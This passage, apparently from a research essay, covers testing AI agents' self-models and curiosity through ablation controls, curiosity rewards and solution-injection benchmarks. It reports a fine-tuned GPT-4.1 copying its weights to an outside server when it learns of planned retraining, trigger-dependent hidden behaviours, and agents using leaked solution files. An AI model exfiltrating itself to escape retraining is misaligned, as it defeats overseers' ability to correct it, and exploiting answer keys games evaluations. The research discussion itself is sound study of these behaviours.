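Each vector that Bozoukov and colleagues found was also specific to one topic. The risk vector and the insecure-code vector pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and using one in the other's setting produced matching reports only 10% to 22% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models may be adopting separate personas for separate contexts rather than drawing on a unified self-model. Reports also get worse when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger, according to work reviewed in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). This makes the reports less useful, because an owner has the most to gain from them when a model's bad behaviour is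 rare and hard to observe.

### Changing an agent without telling it

An agent that uses tools has abilities that a tester can change in minutes. For the invoice-reading agent, the tester could make three kinds of change:

- **Remove a tool.** The agent can no longer look up suppliers in a database. It should stop making plans that rely on the database and pass on the invoices that need it, but keep processing the others.
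- **Shorten the memory.** The scaffold used to keep the last 200 messages in the context and now keeps 50. The agent should start writing down instructions that it will need later.
- **Swap the underlying model.** The new model reads handwriting worse than the old one did, so the agent should ask for more help with handwritten invoices. The tester has to choose tasks on which the two models really differ, because otherwise the old self-model is still correct.

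The tester has to make the change without telling the agent. If the scaffold deletes the database from the list of tools in the context, the agent only has to read the list, much as the drones in AerialClaw read a new BODY.md after a restart. That ability is useful, but to test whether the agent can detect a change, the tester leaves the database on the list and makes calls to it fail.

The tester then counts how many calls fail before the agent stops planning to use the tool, how many impossible tasks it still accepts, and how many possible ones it refuses. Once the tool works again, the agent should resume using it. An agent that simply becomes more cautious after any error would also refuse possible tasks and stay cautious after the repair.

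Some delay is unavoidable when an agent learns about itself from its results. Suppose the invoice agent tracks its success rate over the last 50 invoices that someone has checked, and asks for help when the rate falls below 80%. After a change of model, its true rate drops from 90% to 60%. After *k* more invoices, the tracked rate will on average be

90% − 30% × *k*/50

which falls below 80% at the 17th invoice. By then the agent has made about 7 mistakes. If it tracked the last 500 invoices, it would need 167 invoices and make about 67 mistakes. However, a rate based on 50 invoices typically varies by about 4 percentage points through chance alone, so the faster agent will sometimes ask for help when nothing has changed. To measure these false alarms, the tester needs a group of agents that go through the same procedure without any real change.

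#### Finding out what adjusted

An agent may stop doing something it can no longer do because of its scaffold rather than a self-model. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) separated the agent's contribution from the scaffold's in a simulated mining settlement. Software characters attempt duties such as hauling ore, and a ledger checks each attempt against the state of the simulated world before accepting or refusing it. Marsden and colleagues disabled parts of the characters' decision program, wiped their memories mid-task, and replaced the whole program with a language model. The characters' behaviour changed a great deal, but the ledger never accepted a false claim of finished work. An observer who saw only the accepted work might have concluded that the characters knew what they had done.

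The characters' attempts are more informative. In one condition where characters competed for the same resources, the original characters retried a refused action about 41 times, while the language model gave up. Every refusal came with a reason, but the original decision program did not use it. The tester should therefore record what the invoice agent tries to do as well as what the scaffold allows.

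### Removing, scrambling and replacing

Suppose the invoice agent's self-model is a file of error rates, and the tester wants to know whether the file affects what the agent does. The obvious test is ablation, which here means deleting the file. Ablation alone can't show which property of the file mattered, so the tester can compare it with four other changes.

In this example, 50 invoices are typed and 50 are handwritten. The agent misreads 5% of the typed ones and 40% of the handwritten ones. A person can check 50 invoices and corrects every mistake in them, so the agent has to decide which 50 to send. With its own file, it sends all the handwritten ones, which leaves 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 mistakes on average.

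| Condition | What the agent has | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Its own error rates | 2.5 |
| Ablation | No file, so it sends invoices at random | 11.25 |
| Scrambled contents | The same two rates, attached to the wrong kinds of invoice | 20 |
| Another agent's self-model | Correct rates for an agent that is worse at typed invoices | 20 |
| Placebo | A file of equal length about something else | 11.25 |
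| Renaming | Its own rates in a file called "G0034" | 2.5 |

If the placebo worked as well as the original, the benefit would come from having an extra file in the context. For a module inside a network, the placebo is a module of equal size that receives the same training but no information about the agent.

Scrambling breaks only the link between each number and what it describes, leaving the words, numbers and format intact. If the agent relies on the file's contents, scrambling should do more harm than deletion. If all six conditions gave the same result, the file would have no influence.

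Swapping in another agent's file tests whether the information is specific to this agent, but only if the other agent has different weaknesses. If it also struggled with handwriting, 2.5 mistakes would remain with either file, and the tester would learn only that the information wasn't unique to this agent.

Renaming separates the effect of the label from the effect of the contents. It is most informative when the tester also gives the placebo the heading "self-model". If the placebo then reduced mistakes, the heading alone would be making the agent more careful.

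### A lesion experiment and its wiring

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) ran a removal test on small agents in a grid world. Each agent saw a brief, noisy cue, decided which of two types it was, and rated its confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the decision was right and lost one if it was wrong. A lower confidence counted as opting out, for no points.

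The agents had a shared memory called the workspace and a module called the Self-Model. The module condensed the workspace's contents, the agent's other internal activity and its leaning towards each action into a short summary. After training, Phua replaced the summary with zeros and changed nothing else. The averages are for 20 separately trained agents.

| | Self-Model on | Self-Model removed |
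|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Phua compares the result to blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

Most of this pattern follows from the wiring. The part of the network that produced the confidence rating received only the summary. With zeros as input, it gave nearly the same rating every time (about 0.54), which puts the AUROC at 0.5. The part that chose the answer read the workspace directly and never used the summary, so the lesion could hardly affect accuracy. Phua says the wiring was chosen for this purpose. Training also directly taught the confidence module to predict whether the agent's next decision would be right. The experiment shows that such an agent can be built, but it gives little reason to expect the same separation in an agent that developed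 without this design.

Other results weren't fixed in advance. The summary predicted correctness somewhat better than a standard statistical compression of similar complexity. When Phua emptied the workspace but left the Self-Model in place, the AUROC fell to 0.49, about chance, so the module's confidence was uninformative when it had nothing to monitor.

The effect on behavior was small. An agent with a constant confidence of 0.54 always bets, so at 88% accuracy it earns an average of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 points per decision. An agent that opted out of every wrong decision would earn 0.88. Even a perfect self-model could therefore add only 0.12 points here, despite the large drop in AUROC.

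#### A benefit that survived the removal

Phua's test of robustness is more informative because the wiring didn't determine its result. Phua added noise to the workspace and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 75%. Agents with only a workspace fell to 75% at a noise level of about 0.04, where 1 is the normal size of the signal. Agents that also had a Self-Model stayed above 75% even at 0.50.

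The agents were still robust to noise when Phua switched off the Self-Model and let them act directly from the workspace, which suggests that the Self-Model isn't what filters out noise. A placebo, a trained compression layer of the same size without the Self-Model's task, didn't provide this robustness either (0.023), though this comparison used only five agents. Phua attributes the robustness to how this family of agents is built and trained as a whole.

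Training with the Self-Model may have improved other parts of the network, and that improvement may have lasted after the module was removed. Removing a module after training shows whether the trained agent still needs it. To find out whether the module helped the agent learn, the tester has to train agents without it from the start.

### False self-descriptions that change behaviour

In the invoice example, scrambled contents affected the agent more than no contents at all. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* (2026) reports something similar in language models. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models on 600 questions and answers in which the model says it is artificial general intelligence (AGI). They trained a control version on 600 similar answers in which the model says it is not. They removed from the training answers anything about resisting shutdown or escaping oversight. Another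 model then led each version through scenarios with working tools and tried to provoke harmful actions.

GPT-4.1 gained no new abilities from learning to say that it was AGI, but it behaved differently. Its average score for concerning behaviour was 5.35, compared with 3.90 for the control. In one scenario, the model finds out that its developers are about to retrain it and that it could copy its weights to an outside server. The version that claimed to be AGI copied its weights in both runs, while the control and the original GPT-4.1 never did.

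The effect was not general. The gap was +0.25 for Qwen3-30B and −0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.1, both within the margin of error. Each version produced only 20 transcripts, from a single round of fine-tuning. The control also may not have been neutral. In a separate blackmail test, the GPT-4.1 control blackmailed much less often than the original model, so some of the gap in that test could come from the control becoming safer.

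Readers of the post raised the more basic objection that a model that learns to say "I am AGI" may be learning to lie or boast, and might behave worse as a result. One reader suggested training a model on news articles that report the achievement of AGI as fact. Another proposed training a control model to make a false claim unrelated to ability, such as having hands. If that model also tried to copy its weights, the content of the AGI claim would explain little of the behavior. Rivera and Africa accept that their model seems to be role-playing to some extent, but argue that this may stop mattering once models really are AGI.

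Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that a self-description can influence what a model does without being accurate. A tester who checked only for influence would have counted it as a working self-model. Checking only for accuracy isn't enough either, because a correct file would pass even if it never reached the model's context. The tester needs to find both accuracy and influence in the same decisions. If the invoice agent's file is wrong only about handwriting, the agent's choices should get worse for handwritten invoices and stay the same for the rest.

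### When removal does harm for other reasons

Removing almost any part of a working system makes it worse at something. Marsden and colleagues disabled the part of their characters' program that decides which observations become lasting beliefs, and the characters stopped functioning properly. This failure doesn't show that the part contained a self-model.

The way a tester removes a component can also cause damage. A network that has never received a row of zeros may react unpredictably to one, regardless of what information the zeros replaced. Instead of zeros, a tester can substitute the component's output from a different trial, which looks normal but carries the wrong information. Phua tried both this and random noise, and the AUROC fell to about 0.5 each time.

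The best protection is to predict what should fail and what should not. For example, in another part of Marsden and colleagues' simulation, a tribunal decides who or what caused a mine to collapse. They compared two versions of the program that differed only in whether the tribunal had a rule to consider what people believed before a warning sign appeared. Without the rule, the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases; with it, the number was 4. Both versions left 28 cases unsolved, so removing the rule caused one specific kind of mistake and didn't make the tribunal worse at everything.

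Testers can run a similar check on the invoice agent by giving it the same invoices with no one available to help. Knowing its weaknesses then can't improve any of its decisions, so it should make 22.5 mistakes on average with or without the file. If it still makes more mistakes when the file is deleted, the deletion is harming how well it reads invoices. Testers who disable a curiosity signal can likewise include tasks with nothing to explore.

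It also helps to find a different component whose removal lowers accuracy but leaves confidence ratings as informative as before. Without such a case, confidence may simply be more fragile than accuracy. Phua calls the lesion result a double dissociation, but psychologists normally use that term only when a second lesion reverses the pattern.

Deleting the agent's file may also fail to remove its self-model. If the invoice agent still sends the right invoices without its file, it may be using its log of past corrections, or the model's weights may contain the same information. The tester would have to delete the log as well and then test the agent on invoices from new suppliers before concluding that the agent had never used a self-model.

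## How curiosity differs from random exploration

A four-legged robot learned its own shape more reliably by choosing informative movements than by moving at random, but it also learned something from the random movements. To tell a curious agent from a random one, a tester first needs a way to measure how much an agent learns from an action.

Most of these measures come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If an agent in a maze gets a point only at the exit and never gets there by chance, it has nothing to learn from. Rewards can also be deceptive and lead the agent away from the solution. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that curiosity helps in both cases because it ignores those rewards and leads the agent to discover a variety of skills. In practice, researchers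 usually add a curiosity reward, which the agent computes for itself, to the reward from the task:

total reward = task reward + *β* × curiosity reward

The number *β* sets how much curiosity counts.

### Error, progress and information

Jürgen Schmidhuber's earliest version, from 1990, rewarded **prediction error**. A predictor guesses what the agent will observe next, and the agent earns more the further off the guess is:

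reward = (observation − prediction)²

In a later history of the idea, Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, calls this optimistic, because it assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. In 1991 he switched to rewarding the improvement itself, or **learning progress**, which Oudeyer and colleagues went on to study in robots:

reward = error before learning from the observation − error after learning from it

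A version from 1995 rewards **information gain**, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If *θ* is an unknown fact about the environment and *H* is the agent's uncertainty, the agent can estimate this before it acts:

expected information gain = *H*(*θ*) now − expected *H*(*θ*) after the observation

Schmidhuber compares an agent that sits in the dark with one that watches a screen of random dots. The dark is perfectly predictable and the dots can't be predicted at all, so neither agent can improve its predictions. A reward for learning progress is zero for both agents, whereas a reward for prediction error is high for the one watching the screen.

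What counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a program that searches for statistical patterns, although a short program can generate them. So a tester can't assume that an agent can learn a source just because the source follows a rule.

### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers call the attraction of the random screen the noisy-TV problem. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) describes an outdoor version, in which an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict where each leaf will be, so it keeps earning a reward for watching.

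One solution is to measure prediction error only on things that matter to the agent. Researchers trained one network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Leaves in the background don't help with this, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. A second network predicts how the first will represent the next image, and the curiosity reward is proportional to the squared error of that prediction. With 40% of its view covered by random dots, the agent still reached its goal every time, while a version that predicted the raw image had difficulty reaching it.

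This solution works less well if the agent controls the noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents with a curiosity reward usually learned to reach the exit every time when there was no television, but learned far more slowly when there was one, although some eventually succeeded. Because the agent's action changes the channel, representing that change can help a network trained to recognise actions.

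### Two channels, three agents

Suppose an agent can watch either of two channels that each show a 0 or a 1 at every viewing. One channel shows the flips of a fair coin. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.5² = 0.25. The other follows a pattern, and each viewing brings the agent's prediction 0.1 closer to the truth.

| Viewing | Error on the coin | Progress on the coin | Error on the pattern | Progress on the pattern |
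|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | | 0.25 | |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Three agents start by watching each channel twice and then choose for themselves. They differ only in how they choose:

- **The random agent** watches each channel half the time. It needs three more viewings of the pattern to bring the error down to 0.01, which takes six choices on average. Afterwards it carries on exactly as before.
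- **The error-seeking agent** compares 0.25 with 0.16 and watches the coin. Its error there never falls, so it never goes back to the pattern.
- **The progress-seeking agent** compares 0 with 0.09 and watches the pattern. It reaches an error of 0.01 after three choices. Once there is nothing left to learn, it has no reason to prefer either channel.

The order of the choices matters as much as the totals. Viewed alone, the progress-seeking agent's choices after it has learned the pattern might look random. Its early choices would look the same as those of an agent that prefers whatever it can predict best, since both would choose the pattern. The tester can distinguish these two agents by adding a third channel with a new pattern once the agent has learned the first. An agent that seeks progress should move to the new channel, while one that prefers predictability should stay where it is.

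The progress-seeking agent has to try the new channel to find out that it is worth watching, but it has no record of progress there to give it a reason to try. A curious agent therefore still needs to make some random choices, or follow a rule to try anything new at least a few times.

#### When a coin is worth watching

In the example, the agent already predicts 0.5 for the coin. If it didn't know whether the coin was fair, the first few flips would teach it something. Suppose the agent can flip coin A, which it knows is fair, or coin B, which is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an ideal learner, expected surprise is the sum of the expected information gain and the noise that would remain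 if the agent knew everything about the environment.

| | Expected surprise | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin B | 0.81 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.31 bits |

An agent that seeks surprise flips coin A, and an agent that seeks information flips coin B. If coin B then lands heads five times in a row, it is almost certainly two-headed, and the expected information gain from another flip drops to 0.08 bits.

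The calculation is easy here because there are only two possibilities. An agent exploring a large codebase would have to assign probabilities to every way the code might work, so practical systems use approximations.

### Measuring progress in a noisy world

Learning progress is also harder to measure than it appears from the table. If the agent predicts heads with probability 0.6, its error is 0.36 when the coin lands tails and 0.16 when it lands heads. When heads follows tails, the error therefore falls by 0.20, more than twice the largest drop on the pattern. This looks like progress, although the agent has learned nothing.

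Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes one that uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other learns to estimate the previous version of that predictor's usual error in the same situation. The reward is this usual error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. With pure noise, the rewards from lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out over time.

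One test of the method used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to about zero within 150 steps. With a method that estimates the noise and subtracts it, this took about 400 steps, and the random images earned more reward in the meantime. With a third method, which rewards images that differ from those it remembers, the random images continued to earn more reward.

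Another test used a simulated car on a hill. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that replaced its view with random numbers. Hou and colleagues measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited.

| What the curiosity reward measures | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
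| Error on things the agent can affect (Pathak's method) | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress held up best with noise, but it explored less than the other two without it. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because there were only five runs and they varied widely. Rewarding prediction error can be a sensible choice in an environment with little randomness.

### Removing the curiosity reward

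Designers can test whether a curiosity reward matters by training an agent without it. In one of Pathak and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find a vest 270 steps away in a set of connected rooms, and the task gave a reward only when the agent reached the vest. Agents with the curiosity reward learned to do this every time, while agents without it never did. Pathak and colleagues also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the vest either. This placebo control shows that the agent didn't just need more frequent rewards of any kind.

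In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) used a control closer to random exploration. Their simulated robot learned to follow commands such as pushing a red pillar to the left. It received rewards for success, for random movement, and for observations that changed its estimate of its situation, which they count as information gain. The control robot received only the first two rewards, so it still had an incentive to move at random. They trained the robots on 60 commands and tested them on 120 new ones. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with the curiosity reward carried out 85.1% of the new commands and robots without it 41%. But after 120,000 rounds, the robots without it reached 80.8%, so curiosity mainly made learning faster in this task.

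Comparing agents with and without a curiosity reward is less informative when the curiosity signal also trains the agent in another way. In *What You Think Is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on a model that processes both text and images. Before each action, the agent describes in words what it expects to see, and it earns a reward when the next image doesn't match. Its average score on five kinds of task was 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a similar agent without this reward. But the same mismatch was also used to train the part of the network that processes images, so better image processing could explain some of the difference.

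Li and colleagues also found that the reward soon faded, because a small network that links the descriptions to the images learned its task too quickly. They restored the reward by periodically resetting that network. They argue that the resets make the agent look again at familiar scenes with better vision and notice finer details. But a reset also raises the error on things the agent had already learned, so a high curiosity reward doesn't always mean that the environment contains something new to learn.

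#### Why game scores don't measure curiosity

Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games using only a curiosity reward, without rewarding them for points. With Pathak's method, the agents still scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the games. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to award points for reaching something new. The curious agent did worse than the random one in some games, either because finding something new didn't earn points or because the agent explored inefficiently.

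The agents also learned to avoid dying, even though they received no penalty for it, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. A tester who saw only the score or only the careful play might conclude that the agents were trying to win.

### Five conditions for a curious language-model agent

Language-model agents rarely have a separate curiosity reward that a tester could remove. Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, argue that current agents explore at random and that developers should use the word "curiosity" only for systems that meet certain conditions:

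1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its observations improve those predictions while it works.
3. It chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement remains available after the observations have left the context window.
5. In open-ended work, the agent chooses for itself what to investigate.

An agent needs only the first four to count as curious about a problem someone else has set. The fifth applies when nobody has specified the problem.

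One example is an agent that investigates a new material. A randomly exploring agent generates many hypotheses, tests them in no particular order, and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent uses its competing hypotheses to predict the result of each possible experiment, runs the most informative experiment, and revises the hypotheses. Both agents produce varied ideas and may keep notes, but only the curious one uses its predictions to decide what to do next.

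Their criticism of "curiosity" bonuses for improbable text also applies to systems that generate many different research ideas. They accept that variety is useful, since one idea may work where another fails, but it doesn't help the agent identify which experiment would teach it most. They make a similar argument about memory. The agent Reflexion stores comments on its failures, and the agent Voyager stores code that worked. These memories change how the agents act later, but neither agent has a component that scores predictions about the environment, so neither can choose an action because it would improve those predictions.

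Some existing systems come close to meeting these conditions. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in plain language, revises them after each observation, and uses a curiosity reward to select actions. It does this without changing the language model's weights. Prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting the fifth condition. It chooses its own research questions, but only about datasets that people supply.

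### Four tests and what they leave open

For agents whose workings nobody can inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test for each of the first four conditions.

| Condition | Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts the outcome of an action before taking it | The prediction matches what happens |
| Improve from observation | The agent makes a set of observations, and a control agent doesn't | Its errors on new cases fall by more than the control agent's |
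| Act to learn | The agent chooses between actions that are about equally useful for the task | It prefers the more informative one, but not after the tester disables its curiosity signal |
| Keep the gain | The tester clears the context, once keeping the agent's stored memory and once erasing that too | Its predictions stay accurate only if the memory remains |

An agent could pass the first test using knowledge from training, without learning anything in the current environment. The second test addresses this, but a longer prompt can also change a model's answers. The tester could therefore give the control agent an equal number of observations from an unrelated environment, instead of none.

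The third test needs the most care. Suppose the invoice agent can look up a supplier's number with any of three equally fast commands. The first prints only the number, the second adds a warning code that follows a rule the agent doesn't know yet, and the third adds a random session number. An agent that seeks learning progress should prefer the second command until it has worked out the rule, and then have no preference. An agent that seeks surprise should prefer the third. Without the third command, the tester couldn't tell the two agents apart.

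A language model may also have no separate curiosity signal to disable. In that case, the tester can remove the opportunity to learn by explaining the warning codes in advance. The agent's preference for that command should then disappear if it came from what the agent could learn, but remain if the agent just prefers longer output.

### Does learning within the context count?

The most direct objection to Amayuelas and colleagues is that language models already learn while they work. Through in-context learning, a model's predictions about the environment often become more accurate as observations build up in its context, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two conditions. They argue that it fails the third, because better predictions don't by themselves make the agent look for informative observations, and the fourth, because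 the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context.

They are right that learning from an observation is different from seeking it out, since the random agent in the two-channel example also learned the pattern. They also say that changing the prompt can't get a model to seek observations out, which is harder to defend. A prompt could tell a model to list its hypotheses, predict what each experiment would show under each of them, and run the experiment on which they disagree most. A model that did this would be close to their own description of a curious agent. We would need experiments to find out how well a model would follow such a prompt.

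Elmoznino and colleagues studied a more automatic approach, training a separate network to choose observations that would help a fixed in-context learner. They estimated how much an observation taught the learner by comparing the learner's predictions of later observations when that observation was visible and when it was hidden. This estimate is generally biased. For example, an agent that sees it is standing at a door can predict its next view better, even if it has learned nothing about how the building works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward based on a limited number of such predictions can avoid bias in every environment. When actions don't change the agent's situation, as when a scientist picks one independent measurement after another, their method gets closer to the true information gain as the sequence of observations gets longer. So in-context learning can support curiosity,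 at least in those settings, if something else uses it to choose actions.

The case for the fourth condition, that the agent retains what it learns, is weaker. Someone who forgets everything overnight could still spend the day choosing experiments for what they would reveal. That person's curiosity would be less useful, but it would still explain the choices. What counts as retention also depends partly on engineering. An agent with a very long context window might keep an observation there for a week, while an agent with a short one might save it to a file and reload it the next day. Retention makes a curious agent more capable, and a tester can report it separately from whether the agent chose its actions in order to learn.

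### A definition of design and tests of behaviour

Amayuelas and colleagues say that their category is "computational, not behavioral", so an agent counts as curious because of how it works. Yet their four tests measure only behaviour, and they acknowledge that passing them shows that a system behaves as the conditions require, but not how it does so.

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using only a curiosity reward, then ran it on the third level without further learning. It travelled an average distance of 319, compared with 12 for an agent trained from scratch on that level. Training had given the first agent a way of playing that also worked on the new level, so it explored much better. It would still fail the second condition, because it was no longer improving its predictions or computing how much it might learn.

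Disabling the curiosity reward at that point would change nothing, because it had already shaped the agent's behavior during training. To find out whether an agent is still choosing actions in order to learn, a tester should therefore change what the agent knows. Suppose one copy of the invoice agent has learned only the warning codes and another has learned only the delivery codes. Each should prefer the command that prints the codes it hasn't learned, whereas a fixed habit would lead both to make the same choice. An agent that prefers anything new could still pass, so the tester also needs an option that is new but random, such as the session numbers. Either kind of agent might try that option once or twice, but only one that tracks what it is learning has a reason to give it up sooner than the codes.

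An agent that passes all of these tests must have some process sensitive to what it has learned and what it could still learn, but the tester can't tell whether that process calculates learning progress or uses a good approximation.

### What information is worth when it brings no reward

Information is often useful for earning rewards later, and an agent that seeks it for that reason may not be curious. Researchers who study people and animals separate this motive from curiosity by offering information that can't bring any reward and measuring what the subject gives up to get it.

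Kang and colleagues (2009) showed people trivia questions and let them either spend limited tokens or wait to see the answers. People spent tokens or waited more often for answers they had said they were curious about. They were most curious when they were moderately confident of an answer, and less curious when they had no idea or were almost sure. Curiosity driven by learning progress would follow a similar pattern if people learn most easily about things they partly know.

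Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) offered thirsty monkeys a choice between two symbols. One was followed by a cue that showed whether a large or small drink of water was coming, and the other by a random cue. The choice had no effect on the water, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative cue. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) later found that monkeys would accept less water in exchange for advance information.

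These choices don't fit every definition of curiosity. An informative cue removes the monkey's uncertainty about the next drink, so it provides information gain. But each drink is a new random draw, so the cue doesn't help the monkey get better at predicting later drinks, and its learning progress is zero. The monkeys may also have enjoyed early good news about water more than they disliked bad news. That explanation applies less well to wanting the answers to trivia questions.

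A tester could use the same method to measure how many points an AI agent will give up for information. Suppose one command prints only a supplier's number and earns 10 points, while a second command also prints warning codes. The tester gradually lowers the points for the second command. If the agent chooses each equally often when the second earns 7 points, it is giving up 3 points for the codes. The tester has to make sure that the codes can't help with any later task, and tell the agent so. Otherwise the agent might be giving up the 3 points to earn more later.

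The number of points the agent gives up for information also has to depend on what it can learn. It should give up close to zero points for random session numbers, once it has had a chance to find out that they are random, and fewer points for warning codes as it works out the rule behind them. If the agent still gives up 3 points after it can predict every code, it is doing so for some reason other than what it can learn from the codes.

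## Do language-model agents explore out of curiosity?

Agents doing real work are rarely offered points for information, but they often come across things they weren't looking for, such as a note in a folder or an unfamiliar command on a help page. A curious agent would look into some of them. To test whether language-model agents do this, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, left them the complete solution to their task.

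### Solutions left in plain view

Engländer and colleagues call the method solution injection. It can work with any benchmark that has a known solution for each task, and they used it with three. Terminal-Bench consists of jobs on a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs. In both, they put the solution in the agent's working folder as a file called solution.sh. AppWorld has everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as managing emails and calendars. There they added a command that, according to its help text, "returns the complete solution to this task".

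They counted a solution as discovered if the file or command appeared in output the agent received, and as used if one of the agent's own commands then referred to it, for example to open or run the file. The table gives the ranges for three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Command A Reasoning that they had fine-tuned on command-line tasks. The last column shows how often gpt-oss completed its tasks before and after they added the solutions.

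| Benchmark | Runs that discovered the solution | Runs that used it | Success of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", which they define as the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They tested open models from 2025, so the results don't cover today's strongest models.

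The prompt also raised the Terminal-Bench figures by telling the agents to investigate every file they found. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss used the solution in 23% of runs instead of 37%. Telling it to explore before acting raised this to 29%, and adding "Be curious" raised it by only one more point. Specific instructions therefore helped much more than the word "curious". When Engländer and colleagues instead interrupted gpt-oss as the file appeared and asked it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, it used the solution in 53% of runs.

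With more reasoning, gpt-oss also used the solution more often on Terminal-Bench, in 11% of runs with a low reasoning budget, 28% with a medium one and 37% with a high one. On AppWorld, the rate stayed below 1% at every level. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had almost no effect. This fits Amayuelas and colleagues' argument that varied output is different from curiosity.

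When Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line on SWE-Bench Verified, its use of the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. They suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing instead of examining its surroundings. The editor also improved performance on the original benchmark, so their claim that the settings with the most curiosity give the best task performance holds for the prompts they tried but not for the tools.

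#### Narrow fine-tuning

Engländer and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned versions of Command A, one trained on AppWorld tasks and the other on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version used the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the broadly trained one. The narrowly trained version completed more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but the broadly trained one solved slightly more at least once in ten attempts (69.0% against 65.8%). They take this as a sign that narrow training makes an agent try fewer kinds of solution.

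On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained version used the solution in 40.8% of runs and the broadly trained one in 50.3%. The narrowly trained version also discovered the solution less often, in 65.6% of runs against 79.7%. Of the runs where it discovered the solution, the narrowly trained version used it in about 62%, compared with 63% for the broadly trained one. On this benchmark, narrow training seems to have made the agent less likely to find the solution, but hardly changed how often it used the solution after finding it.

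Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of fine-tuning to make an agent respond better, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared during a task, but none increased use of the solutions.

### Were the agents avoiding a cheat?

A low rate of use might be a sign of good training. Developers try to stop models from exploiting leaked answers, so a well-trained agent might leave a file called solution.sh alone because opening it would be cheating.

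To find out whether agents were rejecting the solutions on purpose, Engländer and colleagues used another language model to classify what the agents wrote after discovering a solution they didn't use. In these runs on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss never mentioned the solution 50% of the time and mentioned it without planning to investigate 45% of the time. In the other 5%, it wrote that it preferred its own approach. It never wrote that the file might be a trap. On SWE-Bench Verified, it didn't mention the solution in 97% of these runs.

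This is good evidence that the agents didn't suspect a trap, but weaker evidence that they didn't see using the file as cheating. The judging model could choose from five categories, and none covered agents that thought using the file would be unfair. Training can also make agents avoid answer keys out of habit, without ever mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Renaming the file provides better evidence. When the same solution was in a file called README.md, gpt-oss used it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost exactly as often as when the file was called solution.sh. An agent has no reason to think a README is a cheat before opening it, so avoidance of cheating probably explains little of the Terminal-Bench result. That explanation is harder to dismiss for AppWorld, where the help text openly offered the answer and agents used it least.

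Another problem is that gpt-oss opens a file called "solution" no more often than an ordinary README, so it may be opening files by routine, without considering which ones are relevant. In that case, some of the runs counted as curious would not show curiosity.

#### A version with legitimate information

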